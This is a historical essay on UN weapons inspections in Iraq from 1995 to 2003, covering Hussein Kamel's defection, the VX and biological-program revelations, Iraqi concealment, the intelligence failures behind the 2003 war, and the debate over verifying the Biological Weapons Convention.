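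### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus met Kamel for about three hours on 22 August, with Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, who took the notes for UNSCOM. On biological weapons, Kamel mostly agreed with what the inspectors suggested. When he said there had been very few missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given UNSCOM that figure five days earlier, so Kamel's answer added little.

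He was more useful when he volunteered information. He said the Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear program, and that Saddam's son Qusay knew where. He also said the Military Industrialization Commission had asked its staff to take documents home. He told the inspectors, "I think you will have a new war of searches."

He insisted that Iraq had kept nothing apart from the launchers and some blueprints and molds. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed," he said, adding that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He was in a position to know, and because he was calling for Saddam's overthrow, a claim that Iraq still had the weapons would have served his cause better. But he was vague about when the destruction had happened, saying at one point that it was after inspections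 began and at another that it was before the inspectors came. In the years before the 2003 war, the governments that accused Iraq gave little weight to his claim that the weapons had been destroyed.

The inspectors also tested Kamel with a document they already believed was a forgery. It looked like a letter to him about the nuclear program, and its first page had arrived by fax in April. Kamel pointed out mistakes in it and called it a fake. His answer counted slightly in his favor, and the forgery was a warning that other people were supplying false evidence about Iraq.

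Ekeus hoped to talk to Kamel again after studying the records, but Kamel accepted assurances from Baghdad and returned to Iraq in early 1996. According to Asia Times, Saddam's security services killed him there. On 23 February, Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said that the family had "cut off the treacherous branch".

### What the records overturned

The farm papers most undermined Iraq's account of VX, a nerve agent it claimed to have made only in a laboratory. After inspectors confronted Iraq with the papers, it admitted in November to making 3.3 tonnes, nearly thirteen times the 260 kg it had previously declared, according to the United Nations' December 1995 report. A 1989 paper proposed a strategic store of a chemical one step away from VX, for use at any time. Iraq also admitted making 65 tonnes of one ingredient, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX. It could not prove that it had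 destroyed the ingredients, so UNSCOM could not rule out hidden stocks.

The papers also showed that Iraq's VX program had continued until December 1990, contradicting Kamel's account. He had said that Iraq stopped the program after its war with Iran ended in 1988, and that he did not remember it restarting before the Gulf War. He may have forgotten, or may have wanted to play down his own part in it.

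Inspectors had known since 1991 that Iraq was trying to enrich its own uranium, which is slow. Iraqi officials now said that after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, the government had ordered a crash project to make a bomb faster, using reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. The IAEA was responsible for checking that Iraq did not divert such fuel to weapons. According to Asia Times, Iraq supported its account with documents about the aborted project.

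Kamel denied it when Zifferero asked. But he said that Iraq had already decided to use the French uranium and had lacked only working centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. So he seems to have disputed the project's progress more than Iraq's intention to take the fuel. He had overseen the program and had a personal reason to minimize it, while Iraqi officials could blame him for whatever they admitted.

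Iraq had also claimed to have declared all purchases by Al Muthanna, its main chemical weapons complex, but the papers showed at least $100 million in undeclared purchases. These mattered because UNSCOM was designing a system to monitor Iraq's future imports and needed to know which suppliers and middlemen Iraq had used.

The papers were less help with biological weapons because they contained only a fraction of that program's records. Officials described some studies that did not appear in the boxes. In November 1995 Iraq handed over a junior military engineer's diary about the destruction of chemical and biological bombs, the kind of record UNSCOM had long wanted. But UNSCOM did not find Iraq's sixth account of the biological program, a 622-page document submitted in June 1996, credible. Estimates of agent production based on equipment capacity and on growth media consumed were both far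 higher than the amount Iraq had declared.

### Monitoring, and the end of Al Hakam

While some inspectors investigated Iraq's past weapons work, others monitored its current activities. Full biological monitoring had begun in April 1995, and by October it covered 79 sites. As far as UNSCOM knew, only five had played a significant part in the weapons program. The rest included 35 universities and research centers, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and eight medical laboratories. UNSCOM had to monitor many apparently lawful sites because Iraq had not truthfully said which ones had helped make weapons.

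Inspectors listed the dual-use equipment at each site, and Iraq had to report whenever it bought, moved or modified any. A team living in Baghdad checked the sites, usually without warning. In six months the team made over 150 visits, and 22 cameras recorded activity at three sites. More than 20 visits were to Al Hakam, so the other 78 sites received fewer than two each on average. UNSCOM had put 45 sites in its lowest category, and monitors may not have visited some of these in that time.

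By then, Al Hakam had survived four years of inspections. In November 1995, Aziz accepted that UNSCOM might have to destroy some facilities but asked it to wait as long as possible. In May and June 1996, a team supervised the demolition of Al Hakam with explosives and buried the remains. It also destroyed the growth media bought for the program and equipment brought from two other plants.

UNSCOM let Iraq keep three industrial chillers from Al Hakam for use in hospitals, and tagged them. Iraq moved one to a factory without giving the required 30 days' notice, and UNSCOM had to put a camera on it. Monitors also found an undeclared biological laboratory at Tuwaitha, and tags twice disappeared from other equipment.

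Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped run the biological monitoring, argues that it worked. According to The Trench's summary of her case, nobody has found evidence of banned biological activity in Iraq while the system was operating, and unannounced visits by resident experts were the strongest deterrent. She was judging her own work, but Kamel had said much the same to Ekeus in 1995, telling him, "You are very effective in Iraq." UNMOVIC also concluded that strict inspections could deter a state by their mere presence, though it doubted other countries would accept such sweeping powers.

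It is harder to say how much of the restraint was due to monitoring. Iraq might have put off biological work anyway while it was trying to get sanctions lifted. Monitoring did not stop Iraq from buying missile parts abroad, even though UNSCOM had monitored its missile industry since August 1994. In 1995 Jordan intercepted a large shipment of missile components on its way to Iraq, and UNSCOM had evidence that they were for banned long-range missiles. UNSCOM detected other secret purchases itself. The biological program would have been harder to restart, because it had lost its main plant.

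### The inquiry into concealment

The boxes at the farm showed that someone had collected records from sites all over the country, moved them and guarded them for four years. The same people could have been hiding weapons, so in March 1996 UNSCOM began looking for the organization that did the hiding as well as the hidden items.

Iraq first said that Kamel had arranged everything with his own staff and two bodyguards from the Special Republican Guard, the unit that protected Saddam. In August 1996 it admitted that more of the unit's officers had taken part, and that they had also hidden production tools and components from all the major missile projects.

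UNSCOM's search soon led to places any government would want to keep private. In June 1996 Iraq refused access to four of six sites, most of them connected with the Special Republican Guard or the Republican Guard. The Security Council passed a resolution demanding entry on 12 June, but Iraq turned inspectors away again the next day. Ekeus then negotiated special procedures for sites Iraq considered sensitive, and Iraq promised immediate access in return.

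Iraq broke the promise in less than a month. In July Iraqi officials stopped a team on a road, saying it ran through "presidential areas". When Iraq finally let inspectors visit the site, they found a transport and communications post of the Special Republican Guard. Iraq acknowledged that vehicles had been moving suspiciously nearby, but said they were carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. It refused to show the inspectors the pillars. When inspectors returned to the site in August, at least two vehicles left while the team was waiting to go in.

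UNSCOM had good reason to be suspicious, since concrete pillars were unlikely to need such secrecy. But the Special Republican Guard protected Saddam as well as weapons secrets, so its officers would have had to keep foreigners away from his movements and communications even if they had no missiles to hide. Delays and departing vehicles were therefore weak evidence of weapons, though the admitted hiding of documents and missile tools was strong evidence of concealment.

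### The standoffs of 1997 and 1998

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, replaced Ekeus in 1997. That autumn Iraq expelled the American inspectors, then let them return after Russia intervened. In February 1998, with the United States threatening to bomb, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and agreed that inspectors could enter eight presidential sites accompanied by diplomats.

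Iraq and the inspectors were still arguing about records that summer. According to the transcript *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, Butler asked for a document that inspectors had found at air force headquarters in July and Iraq had refused to hand over. He also wanted the 1991 directives on what to declare, keep and destroy, and Iraq's own investigation of Kamel's defection.

The directives could have settled much of the dispute by showing what Iraq had decided to keep. Iraq maintained that the order to destroy its biological weapons had been oral. Either at least one of the documents Butler was asking for had never existed, or Iraq was withholding what might have been the best evidence that it had disarmed.

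Two days after the talks, Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections, and at the end of October it stopped the monitoring too. It backed down in November to avoid an American attack. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had still not cooperated fully. The inspectors left the next day, and within hours American and British forces began four days of bombing. Many of their targets belonged to the security services and the Republican Guard. UNSCOM never returned, and the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC a year later.

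### Had the inspectors overreached?

Iraq had complained as early as September 1996 that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. Ekeus rejected the charge as baseless. But in early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. UNSCOM had been intercepting the security services' radio traffic to follow the concealment effort, and it relied on friendly governments to help process the intercepts. According to the newspapers, American agents had also, without telling UNSCOM, hidden listening equipment in the network that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras.

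Iraq argued that inspectors had gone beyond disarmament and were looking into how its head of state was protected, and that a hostile power benefited. The reports made this argument much more credible. Washington openly wanted Saddam gone, and information about his guards' communications would be useful to anyone planning to attack him. An Iraqi official could honestly have believed that letting inspectors into a Guard barracks was dangerous, even if it contained no weapons.

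UNSCOM's defenders could point out that the Council had given it the right to inspect any site, including palaces and barracks. Iraq had also admitted that Guard officers hid banned items. If UNSCOM had accepted that Guard sites were off limits, Iraq would have known where to hide anything it wanted to keep. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who led much of the concealment inquiry, resigned in August 1998 because he thought Washington and the Council were holding inspectors back.

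UNSCOM had good grounds for asking to enter the sites, and its own interception of communications about the concealment effort was at least related to its task. Eavesdropping on the wider Iraqi military was unrelated to that task, and the United States was mainly to blame for it. UNSCOM could not easily have prevented it, because governments supplied about two-thirds of its resources in kind, including aircraft, equipment and experts on loan, and an American U-2 spy plane took its high-altitude photographs. When the Security Council set up UNMOVIC, it required the new inspectors to work as UN employees.

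## The search for Iraqi weapons that no longer existed

When UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, Iraq had almost certainly destroyed its biological weapons and given up trying to make more. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because their leaders believed the opposite. Iraq had done a lot to encourage that belief. It had lied for years, it could not prove that the weapons were gone, and its officials still behaved as if they had something to hide.

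### Why the accounts stayed open

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) lists what Butler's staff still could not confirm. They could not present a material balance for biological weapons because they had "no firm basis for either side" of it. They did not know how much anthrax and toxin Iraq had made, and no inspector had watched Iraqi crews dump it in 1991. For missiles and chemical weapons, they could quantify some of the gaps.

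| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for banned missiles | Destroyed over 500 tonnes in secret | No inventory or other proof |
| Conventional missile warheads | Destroyed in secret | No remains of about 50 |
| Missiles built in Iraq | Destroyed seven | No remains |
| R-400 bombs | Destroyed over 1,000, including 157 with biological agent | About 500 too badly damaged to count |
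| Mustard gas shells | Lost 550 after the Gulf War | No trace of them |
| Chemical bombs dropped in the 1980s | Figure in its declarations | An Iraqi air force document gave about 6,000 fewer |

These gaps did not show that Iraq still had the items. UNSCOM wrote only that it could not verify Iraq's claims, and warned that many of its own totals rested on Iraq's declarations. The gaps still mattered, because a dozen mustard shells that inspectors recovered in 1997 and 1998 contained agent that was still 94 to 97 percent pure.

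Some of Iraq's account was also false. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 biological warheads together in July 1991, but the remains showed that it had not destroyed them all at once, so UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some for longer. After the invasion, an Iraqi official told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) that tanks of botulinum toxin, which Iraq also claimed to have destroyed that July, had been driven around Baghdad on a truck until September or October. Iraq probably did destroy the toxin eventually, but it had lied about the date.

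In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM had to either show that Iraq had kept banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had put the burden on Iraq, which controlled the evidence. UNSCOM was legally right, but its argument assumed that Iraq had proof to give. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam had wanted his scientists to keep their knowledge in their heads, because inspectors might find documents. After inspectors found the air force document in July 1998, he set up a committee to purge the arms industry of records of past programs. UNSCOM remained convinced that the documents existed. Some did, but by then Iraq would have found it almost as hard to produce a convincing file if it had disarmed as if it hadn't.

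### How "unaccounted for" became "still has"

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It repeated the gaps UNSCOM had found in Iraq's accounts, including enough missing growth media to make more than three times the anthrax that Iraq had admitted making. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. A month later American intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had such weapons. They also warned that Saddam would probably have a nuclear weapon within a decade (The World, 2012).

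The CIA hedged more in the paper it released to the public that October. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2005) collected examples, such as a drone program that "most analysts believe" was "probably" meant to deliver biological agents. The column rightly argued that careful readers should not have taken this as proof that Iraq had a working drone. But the hedges were about how Iraq might deliver its weapons, and the agencies stated flatly that the weapons existed.

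The missing 17 tonnes of growth media were evidence of what Iraq might once have made. They added to the threat in 2002 only if Iraq had kept them rather than used or dumped them, and even then they would have been years past their guarantee. Officials who cited the gap as evidence of a current threat needed other support for their case, and much of it came from Iraq's reputation.

In its 2006 review of the failure, the CIA admitted that its analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed. PJ Media (2012) quotes the reviewers' judgment that Iraq's statements had become mostly accurate by late 1995. The National Security Archive highlights the reviewers' criticism that analysts had not looked at events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would. Iraq's history of lying was real evidence, but the analysts let it determine how they interpreted each new observation, so almost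 nothing Iraq did could count in its favor.

On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the UN an intercepted radio conversation in which one Republican Guard commander ordered another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented this as concealment. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that the order was part of an effort to clear out traces of the old programs so that Iraq would comply. An officer hiding a current program could have given the same order.

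Better intelligence might not have prevented the war. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that Washington's main aim was to stop a suspected nuclear program before it could shift the balance of power. A government with that aim can go to war without proof if its suspicions make waiting look more dangerous than attacking.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

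The most specific claim about biological weapons came mainly from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he said Iraq had built seven mobile production units to evade inspectors and that three had already begun making biological agent. He identified six locations and named engineers who had worked on the units.

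The story was detailed, like Pasechnik's, but the Americans could not test it in the same way. British specialists had questioned Pasechnik in person for months. German intelligence handled Curveball and did not let the CIA question him until after the invasion, so American analysts worked from reports of what he had said. His claims also seemed consistent with Iraq's past behavior. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq had removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant, and it moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

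The claim was also unusually hard to disprove, because if inspectors visited a suspected site and found nothing, a believer could say the trucks had driven away. Powell showed drawings of the trucks in his speech.

After the invasion, American forces captured two trailers that some officials took for the mobile laboratories. In *Biological Warfare*, a volume of its 2004 report, ISG concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen and that they were impractical for making biological agents. ISG found no suitable equipment and no documents about a mobile program, and the people Curveball had implicated denied it. Curveball later admitted that he had lied. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, he "watched in shock" as others used his story to justify the war.

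### What UNMOVIC found

UNMOVIC began inspecting on 27 November 2002, after almost four years with no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. The Security Council had just demanded a new declaration and access to every site, and American troops were gathering in the region. On 7 December Iraq declared that it had carried out no banned activities since 1998.

UNMOVIC's inspectors had less to work with than UNSCOM's had in 1991, according to UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003). Iraq had declared some chemical weapons and missiles to UNSCOM, and questions about those often led inspectors to more. For the years after 1998, UNMOVIC had no declared stocks or factories to start from in any field.

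UNMOVIC's staff found about 100 unresolved issues from the period before 1998, sorted them into 29 groups, and listed what Iraq could do to settle each group. They did this partly to keep anyone from "moving the goalposts" once Iraq had supplied the evidence. Iraq could still supply evidence on some subjects, including its biological bombs. In February and March 2003, crews dug up the remains of another 104 R-400 bombs at the old firing range.

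By mid-March the inspectors had made more than 700 visits to about 400 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the 150 km range limit, and Iraq began destroying the missiles under their supervision. They found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making biological or chemical weapons. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge, had complained in January that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In early March he reported that cooperation had improved and that the remaining work would take months.

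Critics of inspections had said beforehand that such a result would mean little. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that imperfect inspections would create a false sense of security, and pointed out that the IAEA had missed Iraq's huge nuclear program before 1990. The institute also worried that if inspectors found little, other governments would lose interest in the long-term monitoring Iraq would still need.

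Supporters of inspections used a different standard. A writer in MERIP (2003), a Middle East research publication, argued that inspections had already worked if the aim was to keep Iraq's capacity acceptably low. By that measure, UNMOVIC didn't have to account for every shell as long as it could notice a factory starting up, and it was well placed to do that while it stayed in Iraq.

The inspectors left in March, and the invasion began on the 19th (Agnew 2007, *Iraqi Weapons Inspections*). According to Time, 4,486 American and 318 allied troops died in the war that followed, along with untold thousands of Iraqis.

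### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) had advantages that UN inspectors had never had. The US-led coalition controlled the country, held many former leaders in custody, and had captured government archives. According to the CIA, Washington created the group in May 2003, after separate military and CIA teams had searched with little success. David Kay, a nuclear inspector in Iraq in 1991, led the weapons search, and Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy chairman, later took over.

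The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had abandoned its biological program by 1996, when UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new one. From the mid-1990s, Iraq's leaders seem to have stopped discussing biological weapons, even at the presidential level, although there were signs of continuing interest in nuclear and chemical weapons. The group was less certain about the 1991 stocks. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 biological bombs and all 25 warheads, and that fragments of up to 25 more bombs might still be in the ground. Any bombs that had survived intact would probably contain only degraded agent.

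ISG also found things that Iraq had successfully hidden. An official had kept cultures for growing biological agents until 2003. Iraq's intelligence service had run a series of undeclared laboratories in the Baghdad area, where a small team tested poisons on people until the mid-1990s. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never knew about these laboratories. ISG did not link them to military weapons, but some had equipment that could have supported weapons work.

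The evidence that Saddam wanted to keep the option of resuming banned programs is more mixed. Several senior officials told ISG that he meant to do so once sanctions ended. His secretary recalled a 1991 instruction to "keep the brains of Iraq's scientists fresh". Two officials described a secret resolution of December 1998 in which Saddam canceled Iraq's acceptance of all the UN's demands. Iraq also repaired missile equipment that UNSCOM had disabled, so its leaders were willing to break some rules.

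But much of the case for intent rests on what prisoners inferred. Tariq Aziz thought Saddam would have restarted the programs, but he also said Saddam had never formally stated this and had repeatedly told ministers to stay out of such work. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear scientists, agreed with Aziz about Saddam's intentions, but he had never heard Saddam state them explicitly either. Men in American custody had reasons to tell their captors what they wanted to hear, or to shift blame onto Saddam.

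Iraq's option to restart its biological weapons program consisted mostly of trained people and ordinary equipment. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq could have restarted an elementary program within weeks or months of deciding to. Many countries with a pharmaceutical industry could do the same, so this capacity is weak evidence of what Iraq intended.

### Why Iraq kept acting guilty

Iraq's leaders could see that suspicion was hurting them. Braut-Hegghammer explains their behavior after 1995 as a cheater's dilemma, in which both confessing and denying kept the sanctions in place. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), Gudrun Harrer, who wrote a history of the nuclear inspections, gives the example of a machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted to having it, they would only have asked what else Iraq had left out. By 2002,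 new admissions would also have strengthened the case for war, as Braut-Hegghammer argued in a talk at Oxford.

Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to cooperate. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. ISG's interviews support her account. Ministers made staff sign statements, on pain of death, that they had no banned documents, but this gave anyone who still had some a strong reason to keep quiet. The arms industry withheld information about its dual-use purchases from the Iraqi directorate that was supposed to enforce the UN's rules.

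One captured report fits this explanation especially well. Husam Amin, the head of that directorate, wrote it privately on 14 August 1995, days after Hussein Kamel fled, to describe what Kamel might reveal. Amin listed several matters that Iraq was still hiding, but he also wrote that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. He was writing for his superiors, so he had no reason to repeat the cover story. Iraq apparently had no biological weapons left by then, although it still had a lot to disclose.

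In 2018, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz offered a different explanation, that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect the security services that kept Saddam alive. While inspectors were investigating those services, the CIA was trying to overthrow him. In June 1996, the month of the standoffs at Special Republican Guard sites, Iraq broke up a coup plot that the CIA had backed. ISG learned that officers had orders to hide Saddam's instructions, war plans, staff lists and anything about his family before inspectors arrived. None of these items was a weapon, but his bodyguards would have wanted to keep them all from an enemy.

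Koblentz's argument explains the disputes over palaces and barracks well. It does not explain why Iraq lied between 1991 and 1995, when it really was trying to save its biological program, and it only partly explains the missing records. Iraq refused to hand over the air force document, for example, largely because its leaders feared that Iran would use evidence of chemical attacks to claim reparations.

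Others think Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an article in a student journal, makes this case from Saddam's interviews with the FBI after his capture. He told his interrogator in June 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react. He may also have thought that the bluff would do him little harm with Washington. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argued that Saddam assumed the Americans must know he had no weapons, and The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reported that he greatly overestimated the CIA.

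Deterring Iran is the weakest of the three explanations. Saddam described his motives after he had lost power, when claiming to have deterred Iran was more flattering than admitting that he could not get his officials to cooperate. His government kept denying that it had weapons, demanded that UNSCOM certify this, and in 2002 let in inspectors who could have exposed the bluff. He plainly feared Iran and may have welcomed any remaining doubt about his weapons, but that doesn't mean he obstructed inspectors to create it.

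### What an empty search is worth

UNMOVIC's failure to find weapons was evidence that Iraq had none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such inspectors would miss weapons that existed. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the failure should change our estimate. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a government is 90 percent sure that a country has hidden weapons. If the country has them, inspectors will miss them half the time. If it doesn't, inspectors will find nothing 95 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent of the time they will find something that looks incriminating, such as an old shell.

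Among 1,000 such countries, 900 would have weapons, and inspectors would find nothing in 450 of them. They would also find nothing in 95 of the 100 countries without weapons. So 450 of the 545 empty searches, or 83 percent, would be in countries that have weapons. After an empty search, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that a country has weapons from 90 to 83 percent, which would hardly change its policy. If inspectors missed weapons only one time in five, 180 of the 275 empty searches would be in armed countries, and the estimate would fall to 65 percent.

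| Chance of missing real weapons | Belief after an empty search, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 83% | 34% |
| 20% | 65% | 17% |
| 10% | 49% | 10% |
| 5% | 32% | 5% |

A government that was 90 percent sure Iraq had weapons should still think weapons more likely than not after a search finds nothing, unless inspectors would miss real weapons no more than about one time in ten. So in March 2003, people could accept the same inspection results and still reach opposite conclusions about Iraq. Someone who says an empty search proves nothing is claiming that inspectors would miss real weapons about 95 percent of the time, and should be asked to defend that figure.

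The same arithmetic applies to obstruction. Suppose a country with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time, and a country without them would do so 20 percent of the time. Obstruction should then raise the government's confidence that Iraq had weapons from 90 to about 98 percent. But if Koblentz is right, a dictator who fears a coup would obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons. If Iraq without weapons would have obstructed them 80 percent of the time, the government's confidence should rise only to 91 percent. American analysts seem to have treated obstruction as much stronger evidence than that.

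Repeated searches help, but less than reapplying the formula each time would suggest. Four independent searches that each miss half the time would lower the belief from 90 percent to about 41 percent. But if a truck leaves whenever inspectors approach, it will probably leave the next time too, so the searches are not independent. New searches add most when they use different methods, such as import records, excavation, or interviews without a minder present.

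Inspectors are also more likely to miss small items than large programs. The UN's inspectors never found the cultures that an official kept until 2003, or the intelligence service's small laboratories, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that no items of that size exist. Al Hakam was much larger, and inspectors walked through it within six months of the ceasefire, but they needed almost four more years to establish its purpose. A large new production program in 2002 would have needed buildings, staff and imported supplies, so UNMOVIC would have had a much better chance of finding signs of it, though it had only a few months to look.

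## The dispute over whether a biological weapons ban can be verified

UNSCOM's inspectors exposed a biological weapons program that Iraq was determined to hide, but over the next three years they could not certify that nothing was left of it. People who worked at UNSCOM agree on these facts but disagree about what they imply for the BWC, whose members have argued since 1991 over whether outsiders could verify that each state is keeping its promise.

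### Two readings of UNSCOM

Nikita Smidovich, the UNSCOM official who took notes when Ekeus questioned Hussein Kamel, thinks the inspectors showed that an international team with enough access could uncover a secret weapons program, which many people had doubted. Stephen Black, UNSCOM's historian, points out that they did so in about the worst conditions imaginable, against a government that lied to and obstructed them. He also credits UNSCOM with reviving efforts to strengthen the treaty.

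Smithson agrees with them, but *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, the notes to her book on the inspections, includes a caution from two former chief inspectors, David Huxsoll and Åke Sellström. UNSCOM often demanded entry to suspect sites at short notice and had armed force behind it. The two inspectors told her that an ordinary arms control body was very unlikely to have either advantage.

Sellström, a Swedish scientist, has since drawn a gloomier conclusion. He coordinated a review of Iraq's biological declaration in late 1997, when UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, wanted a second opinion. Experts of about 16 nationalities met Iraqi officials in New York, Vienna and Baghdad and were never satisfied. They then had to decide how little Iraq could keep and still threaten anyone, and settled on a handful of Scud missiles filled with VX or anthrax spores.

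Inspectors would therefore have had to find a handful of missiles and a small volume of agent in a whole country. The experts thought this extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. They suggested watching the Iraqi scientists themselves, but Iraq refused. Sellström concludes that UNSCOM could not guarantee Iraq was harmless, even with powers that few other governments would accept. He still calls UNSCOM a successful experiment because it found and destroyed the program's infrastructure.

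The two sides are mostly judging different tasks. Smidovich and Black are considering whether inspectors can discover a program with factories, staff and foreign suppliers, while Sellström is considering whether they can prove that a distrusted government has kept nothing at all. American findings after the 2003 invasion support both views. Iraq had no weapons left, so UNSCOM had done better than it knew, as its former deputy chairman Charles Duelfer later remarked. But Iraq had also kept some cultures and run small laboratories that inspectors never found. A treaty body that aimed only to catch something the size of Al Hakam would have a much easier job than the one Butler gave Sellström.

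A treaty inspectorate would still need access, and Sellström's argument is stronger on this point. Iraq admitted filling weapons only after a lost war, years of sanctions, the discovery of its import records and Hussein Kamel's defection. An inspectorate could count on perhaps one of these. The negotiated visits to Soviet and Russian sites better indicate what a powerful state will accept, and they ended without a verdict.

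Optimists can reply that UNSCOM's task was harder than a treaty inspectorate's in one respect. Iraqi crews had scrubbed Al Hakam before any inspector saw it, but a permanent inspectorate might arrive while a program was running and agent was still in the tanks. How much this helps depends on how much warning the host gets. The Soviet institutes were also running in 1991, but they had five months to prepare.

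### The 21 measures and the protocol

The United States had settled its position on verification before UNSCOM had much to report. Ronald Lehman, the US arms control director, told the treaty's members on 10 September 1991 that the ban was "not effectively verifiable" and that his government knew no way to make it so. UNSCOM's first biological team had reached Iraq only the month before.

Other governments wanted to study whether the ban could be verified, and their experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. They assessed 21 possible measures, some for use on site and others from a distance, such as studying scientific publications, interviews and sampling. In September 1993 they reported that some of the measures would help, and according to Smithson, they thought a combination would work best.

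A special conference in 1994 led to negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The negotiators avoided the word "inspection". They called routine inspections "visits" and planned several kinds, including some to randomly selected sites. They used "investigation" for what other treaties call a challenge inspection, which a member can demand when it suspects a violation. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, argued in 1998 that a treaty needs both routine and challenge inspections, and that states must have no right to refuse.

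By April 2001 the negotiators had a complete draft. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify the treaty, and that inspections would endanger national security and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and in 2002 the members settled for yearly discussions. That November another American official, Stephen Rademaker, called the ban "inherently unverifiable".

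Sellström believes, "rightly or wrongly", that the talks failed because UNSCOM's experience had persuaded some governments that effective checks would be intolerably intrusive. UNSCOM probably didn't change many minds in Washington, though it may have hardened American opinion. Lehman and Rademaker said nearly the same thing eleven years apart, and almost all of UNSCOM's work took place between their statements.

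### False confidence and trade secrets

Mahley's first objection rests on a worry about false confidence. If inspectors are unlikely to catch a cheating government, a clean report is weak evidence of compliance. Other governments may still become less watchful because of it, and the cheating government can cite it when accused.

A hypothetical calculation shows how random inspections could miss a weapons program. UNSCOM monitored 79 biological sites in Iraq. If the treaty's 189 members averaged as many, the world would have about 15,000 sites to list. If inspectors made 100 random visits a year, and a government spread a weapons program over ten of the listed sites for ten years, the chance that inspectors would visit any of the ten is about 49 percent. If only one such visit in ten exposed the program (inspectors visited Al Hakam for years), the chance of discovery falls to about 6 percent.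 Random visits would never reach a program kept at unlisted sites.

Supporters of a protocol never expected random visits to be enough on their own, which is why the experts of 1993 recommended a combination of measures. A visit is far more useful when inspectors already suspect the site because of import records or a defector. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that routine visits also give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate, which investigators need so they can compare them with other evidence. Richard Guthrie, co-author of the chronology of the Iraqi inspections, writes CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings.

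The objection also assumes that governments would believe inspectors who reported no violations, but the US government did not when UNMOVIC found no weapons in Iraq.

The worry about trade secrets looks weaker than the worry about national security. David Kelly thought the Russian visits of 1994 were unlikely to have hurt Pfizer's business, but a government that studies dangerous microbes for defense has weaknesses to hide even when it is obeying the treaty.

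### The talks since 2022

For two decades the members hardly discussed verification in detail. In 2022 their Ninth Review Conference, a meeting normally held every five years, created a working group to strengthen the treaty. It gave the group seven topics, including compliance and verification, and encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025.

The working group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision. In December 2024, many members wanted a special conference in 2025 to set up two new bodies, one for peaceful cooperation and one to follow advances in science. Near the end of that session, Russia presented its own interpretation of the group's mandate, and the plan failed.

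Verification had made even less progress. According to Guthrie's August 2025 reports, delegates still had not agreed on what the word meant or what inspectors would check. The diplomats leading that part of the talks wanted any system to be politically acceptable, technically feasible and affordable. Their main proposal was another open-ended working group to study possible measures, including legally binding ones.

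The proposed committee would have plenty to do, because nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since the experts reported in 1993. It would also have to address how much verification is enough, which Guthrie thinks is the central question. He points out that doubling the money for inspections does not double confidence, whereas doubling the money for public health projects should roughly double their benefit.

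The group missed its target. At the members' annual meeting on 15 December 2025, Russia blocked the agenda, and the meeting ended the same day. The members had not held a substantive discussion at the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings either.

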